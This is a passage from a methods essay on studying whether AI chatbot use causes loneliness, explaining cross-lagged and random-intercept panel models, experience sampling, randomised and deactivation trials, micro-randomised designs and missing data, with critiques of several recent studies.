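Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable differences between people can also distort the sign of a lagged effect and the relative strength of the two directions. In the invented case, if an increase in someone's use really reduces their loneliness at the next survey, with a coefficient of −0.10, the correlation between use and later loneliness falls only from 0.3 to 0.25, and the model gives a coefficient of +0.11. If there are instead no real effects, but the loneliness measure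 is more stable, with 80 percent of its variance permanent, loneliness appears to predict later use with a coefficient of 0.22, while use appears to predict later loneliness with a coefficient of only 0.09.

In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) ran simulations in which the model showed effects that did not exist. Some methodologists still defend the model, for reasons that matter when the suspected harm develops slowly.

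### Removing stable differences

Hamaker and colleagues proposed splitting each score into three parts before estimating any lagged effects:

$$L_{ti} = \mu_{Lt} + I_{Li} + L^*_{ti} \qquad U_{ti} = \mu_{Ut} + I_{Ui} + U^*_{ti}$$

Here μ is the average of the whole sample at that survey. The random intercept $I$ is how far the person stands above or below that average throughout the study, and the starred term is the person's temporary departure from their own expected level. The lagged equations then use only the departures:

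$$L^*_{ti} = a_L L^*_{(t-1)i} + b_L U^*_{(t-1)i} + e_{ti}$$

$$U^*_{ti} = a_U U^*_{(t-1)i} + b_U L^*_{(t-1)i} + d_{ti}$$

This is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. Its $b_L$ is a within-person effect. When someone has used a chatbot more than usual, $b_L$ is the expected change in how far their loneliness at the next survey departs from its usual level. The random intercepts absorb anything that shifts a person's answers by the same amount at every survey, such as a shy temperament or a habit of picking high numbers on questionnaires. In the invented case with no real effects, both cross-lagged coefficients would correctly be near zero.

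The model needs at least three surveys, because two can't distinguish permanent differences between people from temporary ones that fade slowly. If loneliness correlates at 0.5 between two surveys, half of its variance may be permanent, or half of each temporary difference may carry over to the next survey. A third survey helps because the correlation between the first and third surveys would stay at 0.5 if the differences were permanent, but would fall to 0.5² = 0.25 if there were only carry-over.

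Counting the unknowns gives the same minimum of three surveys. Measuring two variables at two surveys yields 10 variances and covariances, but the model has 13 unknowns. Three surveys yield 21 for 20 unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the model but leaves little room to test whether it fits.

### Objections to the random-intercept model

The random intercept removes only differences between people that stay constant. In *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues simulated two variables that depended on the same slowly changing state, and the model produced false within-person effects. Unemployment could be such a state for chatbot users. Someone who is out of work for eight months may have more time to chat and fewer people to talk to, even if neither causes the other. Reanalysing data on self-esteem and problematic eating from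 1,856 Dutch teenagers, Sorjonen and colleagues obtained increasing, decreasing and null effects. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) offers a statistical check for whether unmeasured causes that change over time may be present, but the check doesn't show what those causes are.

Usami points to another assumption, that a person's stable level is uncorrelated with their temporary departures from it. This is reasonable if a study begins at an arbitrary point in people's lives, but less so if researchers recruit people who have just installed a companion app, because the loneliest may increase their use fastest in the first weeks. Usami discusses the closely related dynamic panel model as the main alternative.

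For slow harms, the most relevant objection to the model is that it may remove too much. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports that defenders of the older model argue that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences, not temporary ups and downs. The random intercept would absorb any lasting loneliness that chatbot use had caused before the first survey, so the lagged coefficients would not reflect it. *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024) examines a related problem, in which the model estimates a difference as stable when it isn't. In a study lasting a few months, a part of loneliness that changes over several years is hard to tell from a permanent trait.

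*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that random intercepts are not always necessary or better. That is probably right in general. But lonely people may have a lasting tendency to seek out chatbots, and this alternative explanation is so obvious that a lagged effect of chatbot use on loneliness isn't convincing until researchers have dealt with it in some way. If an effect disappears once they add random intercepts, that still doesn't show that chatbots cause no slow harm.

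### Long series of closely spaced answers

Experience sampling gives researchers dozens of answers per person instead of three or four. Asparouhov, Hamaker and Muthén (2018), in *Dynamic Structural Equation Models*, combined time-series analysis with models of differences between people to handle such data. A simple version for daily answers is

$$L^*_{ti} = a_i L^*_{(t-1)i} + b_i U^*_{(t-1)i} + e_{ti}$$

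The main change from the random-intercept model is that the coefficients can differ from person to person, as the subscript $i$ indicates. The carry-over $a_i$ is the share of a departure in loneliness that remains the next day, and $b_i$ is the lagged effect.

Carry-over determines what a small daily effect amounts to when use continues. Suppose an extra hour with a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.10 points the next day, and carry-over is 0.5. After a single heavy day, the rise is 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.025, and soon nothing. If the person keeps up the extra hour every day, each new 0.10 is added to half of what was there before:

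| Days of extra use | Calculation | Rise in loneliness the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.175 | 0.1875 |

The total approaches

$$\frac{b}{1-a} = \frac{0.10}{1-0.5} = 0.20$$

Reporting only the daily effect would therefore understate the effect of sustained use by half. But the rise is almost complete within a week, so these numbers fit a quick adjustment to a new level rather than a harm that grows for months. Such slow growth would require a carry-over close to 1. At 0.9, the total would be 1.0 point, and most of the rise would take about three weeks. The formula also assumes that the hundredth extra hour has the same effect as the first. The habituation in Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt this.

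Loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other without causing a runaway spiral. Suppose that each point of loneliness also leads to half an hour more chatbot use the next day. The person who adds an hour a day then ends up 0.22 points lonelier instead of 0.20. With these figures, a spiral would require each point of loneliness to add at least five hours of use the next day.

Person-specific coefficients matter because the same daily effect can lead to quite different total increases in loneliness. If half of users have a carry-over of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the average is still 0.5. With a daily effect of 0.10, sustained use would raise loneliness by 0.125 points in the first half and 0.50 in the second. The average rise would be 0.31, well above the 0.20 calculated from the average carry-over.

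Trends can distort estimates of carry-over. If all the students in a sample become lonelier as exams approach, their later answers will be above their own averages, and carry-over will look stronger than it is. Removing the trend could also remove a gradual harm, so researchers can let the trend's steepness differ between people and test whether loneliness rises faster in heavier users. However, this test again compares different people.

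Gaps between answers also vary. A participant might answer at 10:40, 13:05 and 18:50, then at 10:20 the next morning. Counting each answer as one step after the last would treat a gap of two hours the same as a gap of fifteen. *Continuous Time Dynamic Structural Equation Models* (Asparouhov and Muthén, 2024) describes the usual approximation, which divides time into equal periods of, for example, two hours and counts periods without an answer as missing. If carry-over is 0.8 per period, 80 percent of a departure remains between the first two answers, which are one period apart. About 51 percent remains across the three periods to the evening answer, and 17 percent across the eight periods from then to the next morning. The paper also sets out a version that uses the exact times.

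### A year of surveys in four countries

The best-known study of both directions among chatbot users is Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. Folk and Dunn invited adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia to complete four surveys, four months apart. 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. The researchers asked how often people had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, which included advice on life decisions as well as companionship.

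More chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, but not a lower score on the broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated or less connected at one survey also tended to report more social chatbot use at the next. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn describes the expected changes as "relatively subtle" and suggests that a chatbot is unlikely to change a person's more stable view of their social life.

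Dunn's explanation is reasonable, but stable differences between people could produce the same pattern in an ordinary cross-lagged model. In the invented case above, false effects appeared in both directions when use and loneliness were equally stable. When the loneliness measure was more stable, the false effect of loneliness on use was more than twice as large as the reverse. How well the findings show change within a person therefore depends on whether the analysis separated out stable differences. The abstract reports that increased use predicted increased loneliness, but researchers often describe ordinary cross-lagged results the same way, so this wording doesn't show which kind of analysis was used. The abstract also gives the directions of the associations without their sizes, and a statistically significant association in a sample this large could be too small to matter.

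In each survey, only 26 to 30 percent of participants reported any social use of chatbots, so the evidence on changing use comes largely from a minority of the sample. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The study is a good reason to take the two-way account seriously, but it is weak evidence of how much lonelier chatbots make people.

### A year with Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026, researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users. Many dropped out, and 439 answered a second survey about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start still did so a year later (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), and had also come to use them more for companionship (0.32) and to confide in them more (0.28). Among the 331 still using chatbots, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of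 companionship rose from 173 to 217.

Some of the apparent escalation depends on how companionship is measured. People who named companionship as their main purpose in the first survey later used chatbots more intensively. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions of the relationship, the association was close to zero (0.03).

The paper's headline finding is that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being. However, chatbot use in the first survey did not significantly predict well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use (coefficients of −0.03 to −0.04). The significant results were indirect: earlier use predicted later use, and later use was associated with lower well-being. These indirect associations were small (−0.02 to −0.03). Later use and well-being were also measured in the same questionnaire,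 so, as with a one-off survey, the link between them can't show which came first.

The evidence that chatbots displace human contact has this problem too. People who reported more chatbot use in the second survey also reported less time with others in person, and people with less in-person time reported lower well-being. The researchers measured in-person time only in that second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. Their main equations also did not include a path from earlier well-being to later chatbot use, so the study did not really test which came first.

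To test what would happen if the relevant use had occurred between the surveys, they simulated it as a weighted mix of the first and second measurements. The association with well-being stayed negative for every mix, which they take as a sign of robustness. But it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey, which we'd also expect if the result came mainly from answers given at the same time. With only two surveys, they could not have used a random-intercept model. They recommend that future studies use three or more surveys, experience sampling or continuous logs.

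### A semester of AI support among Chinese students

In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 students in China the minimum three times, about eight weeks apart. Hu measured how supported students felt by AI tools, which is different from how much they used them, since a student could feel well supported by one conversation a week.

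Students who felt more supported by AI midway through the semester were less lonely at the end of it (−0.17), but the association was not significant over the first eight weeks (−0.04). Feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social interaction at the next survey (about 0.16 in both intervals), and more anxious students were lonelier later. The product of these two links is an indirect association of about 0.04, which offsets only a small part of the −0.17. The association between AI support and lower loneliness was −0.29 among students with plenty of support from other people and practically zero among students with little, who presumably needed help most.

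The apparent benefit and harm both come from an ordinary cross-lagged model. Hu also tried a random-intercept model, but it did not converge, meaning that the software found no stable solution. This can happen when three surveys contain too little information for the model, and it does not show that stable differences between students are absent. Hu's first cross-lagged model fitted poorly until he added direct paths from each variable in the first survey to the same variable in the third. Lasting differences between students would make such paths necessary. Students who are always socially anxious may also find AI unusually supportive, in which case the support need not have made them anxious. Hu's model included some reverse paths, but the reported results focus on the paths from AI support.

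The share of students above a common cutoff for depression rose from 55 percent in the second survey to 73 percent in the third, while the average score and its spread barely changed. These figures are hard to reconcile, which matters because Hu adjusted the main results for depression. With the fewest adjustments, the association between AI support and later loneliness was −0.09, about half as large as in the main results.

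### Why coming first is not enough

Lagged prediction rules out some explanations, since loneliness that began in September can't have caused chatbot use in May. But a shared cause may affect chatbot use before it affects loneliness. Someone whose closest friend is about to move abroad may talk to a chatbot about it in May and feel isolated only in September, after the friend has gone. Chatbot use would then predict the isolation well, even if it had no effect. Folk and Dunn asked about relocations, breakups and other major events in participants' own lives, which helps account for some such causes. A friend's departure or a slow withdrawal from social life would be harder to record.

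Questions about long periods also make the order of events unclear. Folk and Dunn's participants reported their chatbot use and isolation over the past four months. If someone felt isolated in February and began using a chatbot in March, the same survey would record both, and the model would treat them as simultaneous. It would then use the March chats to predict isolation in the following months.

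Surveys taken months apart can miss an effect that fades within days, so finding no lagged association doesn't show that there is no effect. If use does predict loneliness four months later, a lingering mood from individual chats can't be the reason. Either people have kept up their use, or something slower has changed, such as how often they see their friends.

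## Finding causes: assigned use, withdrawal and day-by-day randomisation

Shared causes of chatbot use and loneliness can mislead researchers within a single day as well as over several months, and asking people more often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone has a bad day about twice a week. On bad days they chat for 40 minutes and rate their loneliness at 60 out of 100 in the evening. On other days they chat for 10 minutes and rate it at 40. Their loneliness is 20 points higher on days when they chat for 30 minutes more, and a hundred days of data would give a very precise estimate of that association. But the bad days might have ended at 65 without the chatbot, in which case it was helping.

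A researcher could also ask how people feel before each chat, and compare only evenings that started equally badly. This removes only some of the bias, because two evenings can start with the same rating and still differ in ways that matter. Someone lonely after a quarrel may chat longer and stay lonely longer than someone lonely because a friend cancelled dinner.

The effect of chatbot use on a person is the difference between two outcomes over the same period:

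$$\text{effect} = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

Here $Y(1)$ is how lonely the person would be with the chatbot and $Y(0)$ is how lonely they would be without it. Nobody can observe both. But if people are assigned the chatbot at random, the group without it shows how lonely the group with it would have been, on average, without the chatbot.

### Four weeks with Ash

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a study without such a comparison. It followed 1,284 people who started using Ash between January and June 2026. Ash is a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The app asked users one question on each topic at the start and again in the fourth week.

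| Question | Average at the start | Average in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 4.96 | 5.46 |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1–9) | 4.50 | 5.03 |
| Sleep quality (0–10) | 4.38 | 5.02 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 4.83 | 5.10 |
| Belief in having special abilities (1–4) | 2.19 | 2.18 |

The first four changes are between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations, and with this many people they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The last question was meant to detect inflated self-perception, which some psychiatrists fear flattering chatbots encourage.

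People felt better after four weeks, but they might have felt better anyway. Many people probably download a mental health app when they feel worse than usual. Suppose the average user's life satisfaction was one point below its normal level when they downloaded the app, and half of that dip went away within four weeks without any help. The average would then rise by half a point, exactly as it did in the study. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Individual answers fluctuated a lot, since life satisfaction at the start accounted for only 28 percent of the variation four weeks later.

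The seasons may have contributed too. Most people in the northern hemisphere who join between January and June will answer the second questionnaire when the weather is warmer and the days are longer, and that alone could get them out of the house an extra quarter of a day per week.

Van Swearingen and colleagues, all of whom have worked for Slingshot AI or received money from it, acknowledge that regression to the mean or natural recovery could explain the changes. They also point out that sleep improved about as much as it did in a group of patients taking medication. But patients in drug studies also recover partly on their own, so a similar improvement doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as the medication. A drug's effect is how much more patients improve on it than on a placebo.

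Without a comparison group, it is just as hard to rule out harm. The researchers found no sign that Ash isolated its users, who left home slightly more often in week 4, on an average of 5.1 days. But if they would have gone out on 5.3 days without the app, Ash slightly reduced how often they left home. Similarly, belief in special abilities may have stayed flat because Ash had no effect on it, or because Ash caused a small increase that offset a natural decline.

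The study also found that each additional day of using Ash was associated with a life satisfaction score 0.027 points higher in week 4, after adjustment for the starting score. Ten more days of use would correspond to a difference of about a quarter of a point. The researchers suggest encouraging users to come back regularly. But people for whom the app was working had more reason to come back, and people who were recovering may have had more energy for a daily routine. The sample also leaves out most people who gave up on the app early, because it includes only those who answered the week 4 questionnaire inside the app.

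### Adjusting for how much people used the chatbot

The protocol above takes its questionnaires from a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). There was no group without AI, so the trial can only compare different kinds of chatbot use.

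The researchers' conclusions changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, they reported differences between the conditions after adjusting for how much each person used the chatbot per day. Voice at first looked better than text for loneliness, for example, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. In the revised abstract, they report no significant effect of the conditions, but they found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

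Adjusting for how much people use a chatbot can create a difference where none exists, because use comes after the random assignment and partly results from it. The adjustment is meant to avoid comparing heavy users of one chatbot with light users of another. In an invented example, 100 people get a text chatbot and 100 get a voice chatbot. Half of each group are lonely and score 60 at the end, and the other half score 40. Neither chatbot affects these scores. Lonely people use both chatbots more, and everyone finds the voice chatbot more appealing.

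| Chatbot | Heavy users | Light users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 lonely, 10 not lonely; average 56 | 10 lonely, 40 not lonely; average 44 | 50 |
| Voice | 48 lonely, 32 not lonely; average 52 | 2 lonely, 18 not lonely; average 42 | 50 |

The two groups have the same average, as they should. But among heavy users, people with the voice chatbot are 4 points less lonely, and among light users, 2 points less. This happens because heavy users of text are mostly lonely people, while the voice chatbot also attracts many heavy users who aren't lonely. A researcher who adjusts for use would wrongly conclude that voice protects people from loneliness, because random assignment made the whole groups comparable but not the heavy users within them.

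Adjusting for how much people use a chatbot can also hide a real effect. If an engaging voice makes people lonelier because they spend an extra half hour a day talking to it, comparing people with equal use will miss that harm.

The differences in the March version may not have arisen in either of these ways. With nine conditions and four main outcomes, some could have been due to chance. The comparison of whole groups is still more trustworthy, and there was no clear difference in it between text and voice or between topics. Researchers can safely adjust for anything they measured before the assignment, including how much people used chatbots in the previous month.

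The finding about people who chose to use the chatbot more comes from a randomised trial, but it is observational because the trial did not randomise how much they chatted. In the Ash study, by contrast, people who came back on more days did better. Both findings could be true, since Ash is a different product and its users wanted help. But if lonely people chat more, and people who benefit from a chatbot also chat more, either result can appear even when the amount of use has no effect.

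Low use also limits the trial's main result, that text and voice hardly differ. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, or 140 minutes over the four weeks. The median Ash user in Van Swearingen and colleagues' sample spent about 2,340 minutes in the app over the same length of time, or 84 minutes a day, although some of this may have been idle time with the app open. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about how text and voice compare for people who chat for more than an hour a day.

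### Choosing the comparison group

The large French trial has a group that was not assigned to use AI, although some of its members would have used it anyway. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked the other participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. The request substantially increased social and emotional use of AI, and it also increased loneliness and depressive feelings.

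Because chance decided who received the request, it offers a sounder way to estimate the effect of use than adjusting for use does. The researcher divides one difference between the groups by another:

$$\text{effect per conversation} = \frac{\text{difference in average loneliness}}{\text{difference in average number of conversations}}$$

If the request led to 20 more personal conversations per person and raised loneliness by one point, each additional conversation raised it by 0.05 points on average. The calculation compares whole groups, so it isn't biased by lonelier people chatting more. But it assumes the request affected loneliness only through the conversations. That is doubtful, because an instruction to talk about personal matters every day might make people dwell on their loneliness even on days when they skipped the chat.

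The group that carried on as usual had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending time on personal matters every day. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making a person less inclined to go out. Writing in a diary could conceivably do the same. According to the analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), participants recorded for themselves whether they had chatted, and the researchers did not see the conversations, so they could not check what people had dwelt on. The trial also surveyed people only twice, according to its registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), so it can't show whether loneliness rose in the first few days or throughout the month.

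In the Canadian trial with first-year students, by contrast, every group had a daily task, even if it was only to write a sentence in a journal. UBC reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but that students responded in kind more often when talking to a person. Only the students with human partners became less lonely. The researchers suggest this may be because they were able to care for somebody else, though the trial did not vary this separately. After the trial ended, these students were also the most likely to keep texting.

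*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* also gave its comparison group a task, playing word games, and found no overall effect of the companion chatbot on social health after three weeks. With 183 people in two groups, the margin of error for a difference between the groups is about 0.29 standard deviations before adjusting for earlier answers, so this trial too could easily have missed a small harm or benefit.

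These trials can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions.

| What the comparison group does | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|
| Uses another version of the chatbot | How should companies design chatbots? |
| Carries on as usual | What happens if we encourage people to chat with AI? |
| Does another daily task | Does the chatbot add anything to the routine? |
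| Talks to a person | Can a chatbot replace human company? |
| Keeps using AI while others stop | What would current users gain or lose by stopping? |

### Paying people to stop

The deactivation experiment addresses the last of these questions. Zhao and colleagues note that trials which introduce people to AI can study only new users, and that people who have never used AI are becoming harder to find. Their 625 participants all used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for fourteen days in one group and for one day in the comparison group. The researchers included the one-day break so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study.

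The relative fall in loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The true effect could therefore be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or on broader measures of psychological well-being.

Participants also completed eleven short daily surveys, which asked how they felt, how many people they had interacted with, and how much time they had spent socialising and working. Averaged over the two weeks, the difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant (0.13 standard deviations, p = 0.077). But it grew by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the two weeks, and this growth was highly significant. The difference in the number of people they interacted with also grew, by 0.014 a day.

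The daily answers show that the difference in social contact was still growing when the experiment stopped, which a single survey at the end could not have shown. An experiment of two or three days would probably have found little, and one of two months might have found more, unless the growth soon levelled off. The gradual increase is also some evidence that people weren't just reporting what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since they could have done that from the first day. Reported working time did not differ between the groups, so people off AI weren't just giving higher numbers to every question.

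The daily surveys did not ask about loneliness, so we can't tell whether it fell as contact rose. Zhao and colleagues tested whether social life one week into the experiment accounted for loneliness at the end. In separate analyses, time spent socialising accounted for a reduction in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social interactions for a reduction of 0.054. These estimates have the same weakness as adjusting for use, since someone who was about to feel less lonely for other reasons may already have been going out more in the first week.

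People's own accounts only modestly support the explanation. When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5 percent of the answers described an improvement and 42.3 percent described little or no change. Only 7.7 percent mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 9.2 percent mentioned free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices. If less time on devices is the main reason, giving up another app might have worked as well.

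### Money, expectations and hidden use

Participants in the fourteen-day group received an $80 bonus if they stayed off AI, while those in the other group received $5.71 for staying off it for one day. The extra money could have affected how people felt, but we would expect it to affect their general mood at least as much as their loneliness, and mood did not change.

The payment probably matters more for its effect on who took part. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort every night would probably want more than that. The experiment therefore leaves out many of the people most likely to be dependent, who could react quite differently to losing AI. For example, they might become lonelier at first.

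People who give up ChatGPT for a study know they have given it up, whereas patients in a blinded drug trial don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Anyone who believes that technology isolates people may therefore feel more connected after two weeks without ChatGPT simply because they expect to. The absence of any effect on mood is evidence against a general feeling of self-improvement as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a more specific expectation about loneliness.

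The follow-up gives another reason to take expectations seriously. Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. By then people were free to use AI again, and among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. If using AI makes people lonely, we might expect the benefit to shrink once they go back to it. It could have lasted because people kept up the contacts they had made, or because they still thought of themselves as having cut down. The follow-up also had fewer participants, so the increase from 0.10 to 0.16 could easily be noise.

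The researchers could not see all AI use. Their extension blocked websites in Chrome and checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes conversations from every device. It could not detect someone using Gemini on a phone, a second ChatGPT account or an assistant inside a word processor. The researchers also asked participants whether they had used AI, but those in the fourteen-day group stood to lose $80 by admitting it.

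Among the 500 people who completed the final survey, 81 percent of the fourteen-day group and 92 percent of the one-day group fully followed the rules, as far as the researchers could tell. Both groups include people who broke the rules, so the estimate of 0.10 is the effect of being asked and paid to stop. If only the people who stayed off AI completely became less lonely, the effect among them would be about 0.10 / 0.81 = 0.12. If some people hid their use, this figure would be higher.

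Comparing only the people who adhered would be a mistake. Staying off AI for two weeks takes more determination than staying off for a day, and it is probably easier for people who have friends they can ask for help. Those who adhered in the fourteen-day group would then be better connected than those who adhered in the one-day group, for reasons unrelated to AI. People who left before the final survey pose a similar problem, particularly because more of them came from the one-day group.

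### Why withdrawal is not adoption in reverse

Zhao and colleagues' estimate of a tenth of a standard deviation is the effect of stopping ChatGPT use on loneliness, and the harm that accumulated during use could be much larger. Some changes from years of use can't be undone in two weeks. If someone has lost touch with a colleague they used to ask for advice, deleting an app doesn't restore the friendship.

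The opposite error is also possible. A fortnight without AI is new and has a fixed end, so people may make an effort to see others that they would not keep up for a year. They also know what they are missing and may find temporary substitutes, whereas people who have never used AI have settled routines that don't depend on it.

The effects of using or giving up a chatbot also depend on whether other people use one. A participant who gives up ChatGPT still has colleagues who use it and who may have become less used to asking or answering questions. One person's withdrawal therefore can't show what their social life would be like if nobody around them used AI. Similarly, the first person in an office to get a chatbot can still talk to colleagues who don't have one, so their experience can't show what would happen if everyone had one. A study of these wider effects would have to randomise whole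 workplaces or schools.

Even so, the French trial and the deactivation experiment agree. People became lonelier when they used AI more in the French trial, and less lonely when they used it less in the deactivation experiment. The French trial involved personal conversations and the deactivation experiment mostly practical tasks, so the mechanisms may differ. The agreement makes it less likely that either result is a fluke or comes from the effort of changing habits, since that effort would have had to make people lonelier in France and less lonely in the United States. It does not rule out that participants in both trials believed AI is isolating and answered accordingly.

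### Switching a feature at random, day by day

All the trials so far assign each person to a condition once. In a micro-randomised trial, each person is randomised again on every occasion, so the same person sometimes gets a feature and sometimes doesn't. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues set out this design in 2015 for health apps that send suggestions to people's phones, such as a reminder to go for a walk.

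A companion chatbot could, for instance, end some conversations by suggesting that the user contact a friend. Each time a participant finishes a chat, the software randomly chooses, with a probability of one half, whether to add the suggestion. The next evening, the participant reports in a short survey how many people they have talked to. A bad day can still make a person chat more and see fewer people, but it can't affect the random choice, so bad days are equally common with and without the suggestion.

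The quantity that such a trial estimates is the average effect of the feature on an outcome soon afterwards:

$$\beta_t = E\left[\,Y_{t+1}(A_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}, 1) - Y_{t+1}(A_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}, 0)\,\right]$$

- $A_t$ is 1 if the feature is on at occasion $t$ and 0 if it is off.
- $Y_{t+1}$ is the outcome measured after occasion $t$ and before the next one.
- $A_1$ to $A_{t-1}$ are the results of the earlier random choices, which are the same in both terms.
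- $E$ is the average over the people who are using the chatbot on that occasion.

The effect is the difference the feature makes today, given whatever mixture of on and off people have already had. If the feature is always switched on with a probability of one half, the researcher can estimate the effect by subtracting the average outcome after "off" occasions from the average outcome after "on" occasions. They can also estimate it separately for each week, to see whether people stop responding to the suggestion, or for weekdays and weekends. Because the estimate averages only over occasions when people open the chatbot, it doesn't describe what the feature would do for someone who has stopped using the chatbot.

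The design yields a lot of information from each participant. A hundred people with 28 conversations each provide 2,800 random assignments, and stable differences between people have little effect on the comparison.

### Effects that carry over

The weakness of micro-randomised trials is that the treatment on one occasion can affect outcomes on later ones. Suppose a warm tone lowers a person's loneliness by 2 points on the same evening, but each warm conversation also raises it permanently by 0.1 points, because the person makes a little less effort with friends. A trial assigns the tone at random on each of 60 evenings. On any evening, people with the warm tone are 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 points less lonely than people with the neutral tone, so the trial shows a benefit.

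By the end, each person has had about 30 warm conversations and is 3 points lonelier as a result. The comparison doesn't show this, because it affects "on" and "off" evenings equally. Someone who had the warm tone on all 60 evenings would have gained 6 points of lasting loneliness and would get 2 points of relief on the last evening, leaving them 4 points lonelier than someone who never had it. The micro-randomised trial correctly estimates the warm tone's effect on the same evening, but that estimate has the wrong sign for deciding whether to make the chatbot warm.

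Researchers can look for carry-over by testing whether yesterday's random choice predicts today's outcome. This works for effects that last a day or two. They could also compare people who got the feature often with people who got it rarely, but chance gives everyone a similar amount. With 28 occasions and a probability of one half, about 95 percent of people would get the feature 9 to 19 times, which is a narrow range for estimating the difference between never having the feature and always having it.

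A chatbot with a memory creates further problems. If it was affectionate on Monday and formal on Tuesday, the user may be hurt by the change, and that reaction would look like an effect of the formal tone. The chatbot's notes from Monday could also make it warmer on Tuesday than intended. Longer periods help with both problems. For example, a trial could switch the tone once a week and ignore users' answers from the first two days after each switch. But this leaves far fewer random choices, and it removes only carry-over effects that fade within those two days.

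Day-by-day randomisation can't measure most slow harms. A skill lost through chatbot use doesn't return on the days when the chatbot is switched off. Emotional dependence, lost friendships and gradual changes in belief also persist from one day to the next, and an effect that appears only after several weeks can't be traced to any one day's random assignment. The design is much better suited to studying the small steps that might lead to such harms, such as whether a flattering reply makes people come back sooner. It is also a good way to test safeguards meant to work within hours, such as a suggestion to take a break.

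One compromise is to randomise at two levels. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to have the warm tone in 20 percent of their conversations and the other half in 80 percent, with the warm conversations chosen at random in both groups. Comparing evenings within each person would show the immediate effect, while comparing the two groups would show the effect that builds up over time. In the example above, the 80 percent group would have had 36 more warm conversations after 60 evenings and 3.6 more points of lasting loneliness.

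The second comparison is an ordinary randomised trial, which has to last as long as the harm takes to develop. Loss of skill might take a year. At the rate Zhao and colleagues paid, it would cost $2,080 to pay one person to go without AI for that long, and many of the people who rely on it most would probably still refuse.

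## Missed surveys and dropout

Long studies lose data when people refuse to take part, when participants leave before the end (attrition), and when those who stay miss some of the signals to complete a survey. Response compliance is the share of signals or scheduled surveys that participants answer.

Refusals to take part mostly limit whom the results apply to. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users for their deactivation experiment. Of these, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for the payment, 1,250 met all the criteria and were invited to the first survey, and 625 entered the experiment. All these losses came before random assignment, so they can't explain a difference between the groups.

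Refusals can distort results more in a survey without random assignment. Suppose people join a survey about companion apps either because they love their app or because they are lonely and want something to do. The participants who don't love their app will then mostly be lonely, so loving the app will seem linked to less loneliness, even if the two are unrelated among all users.

Attrition and missed signals happen after the random assignment, so they can make groups differ that were comparable at the start.

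### When missing answers bias a result

If a server fault deletes the data of a random fifth of participants, the margins of error grow by about 12 percent and the estimates stay right on average. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. More often, whether someone answers depends on who they are or how they feel. Let $R$ be 1 if a person answers and 0 if they don't, let $Y$ be the answer they gave or would have given, and let $X$ be everything the researcher has recorded about them. The data are missing at random if

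$$P(R = 1 \mid Y, X) = P(R = 1 \mid X)$$

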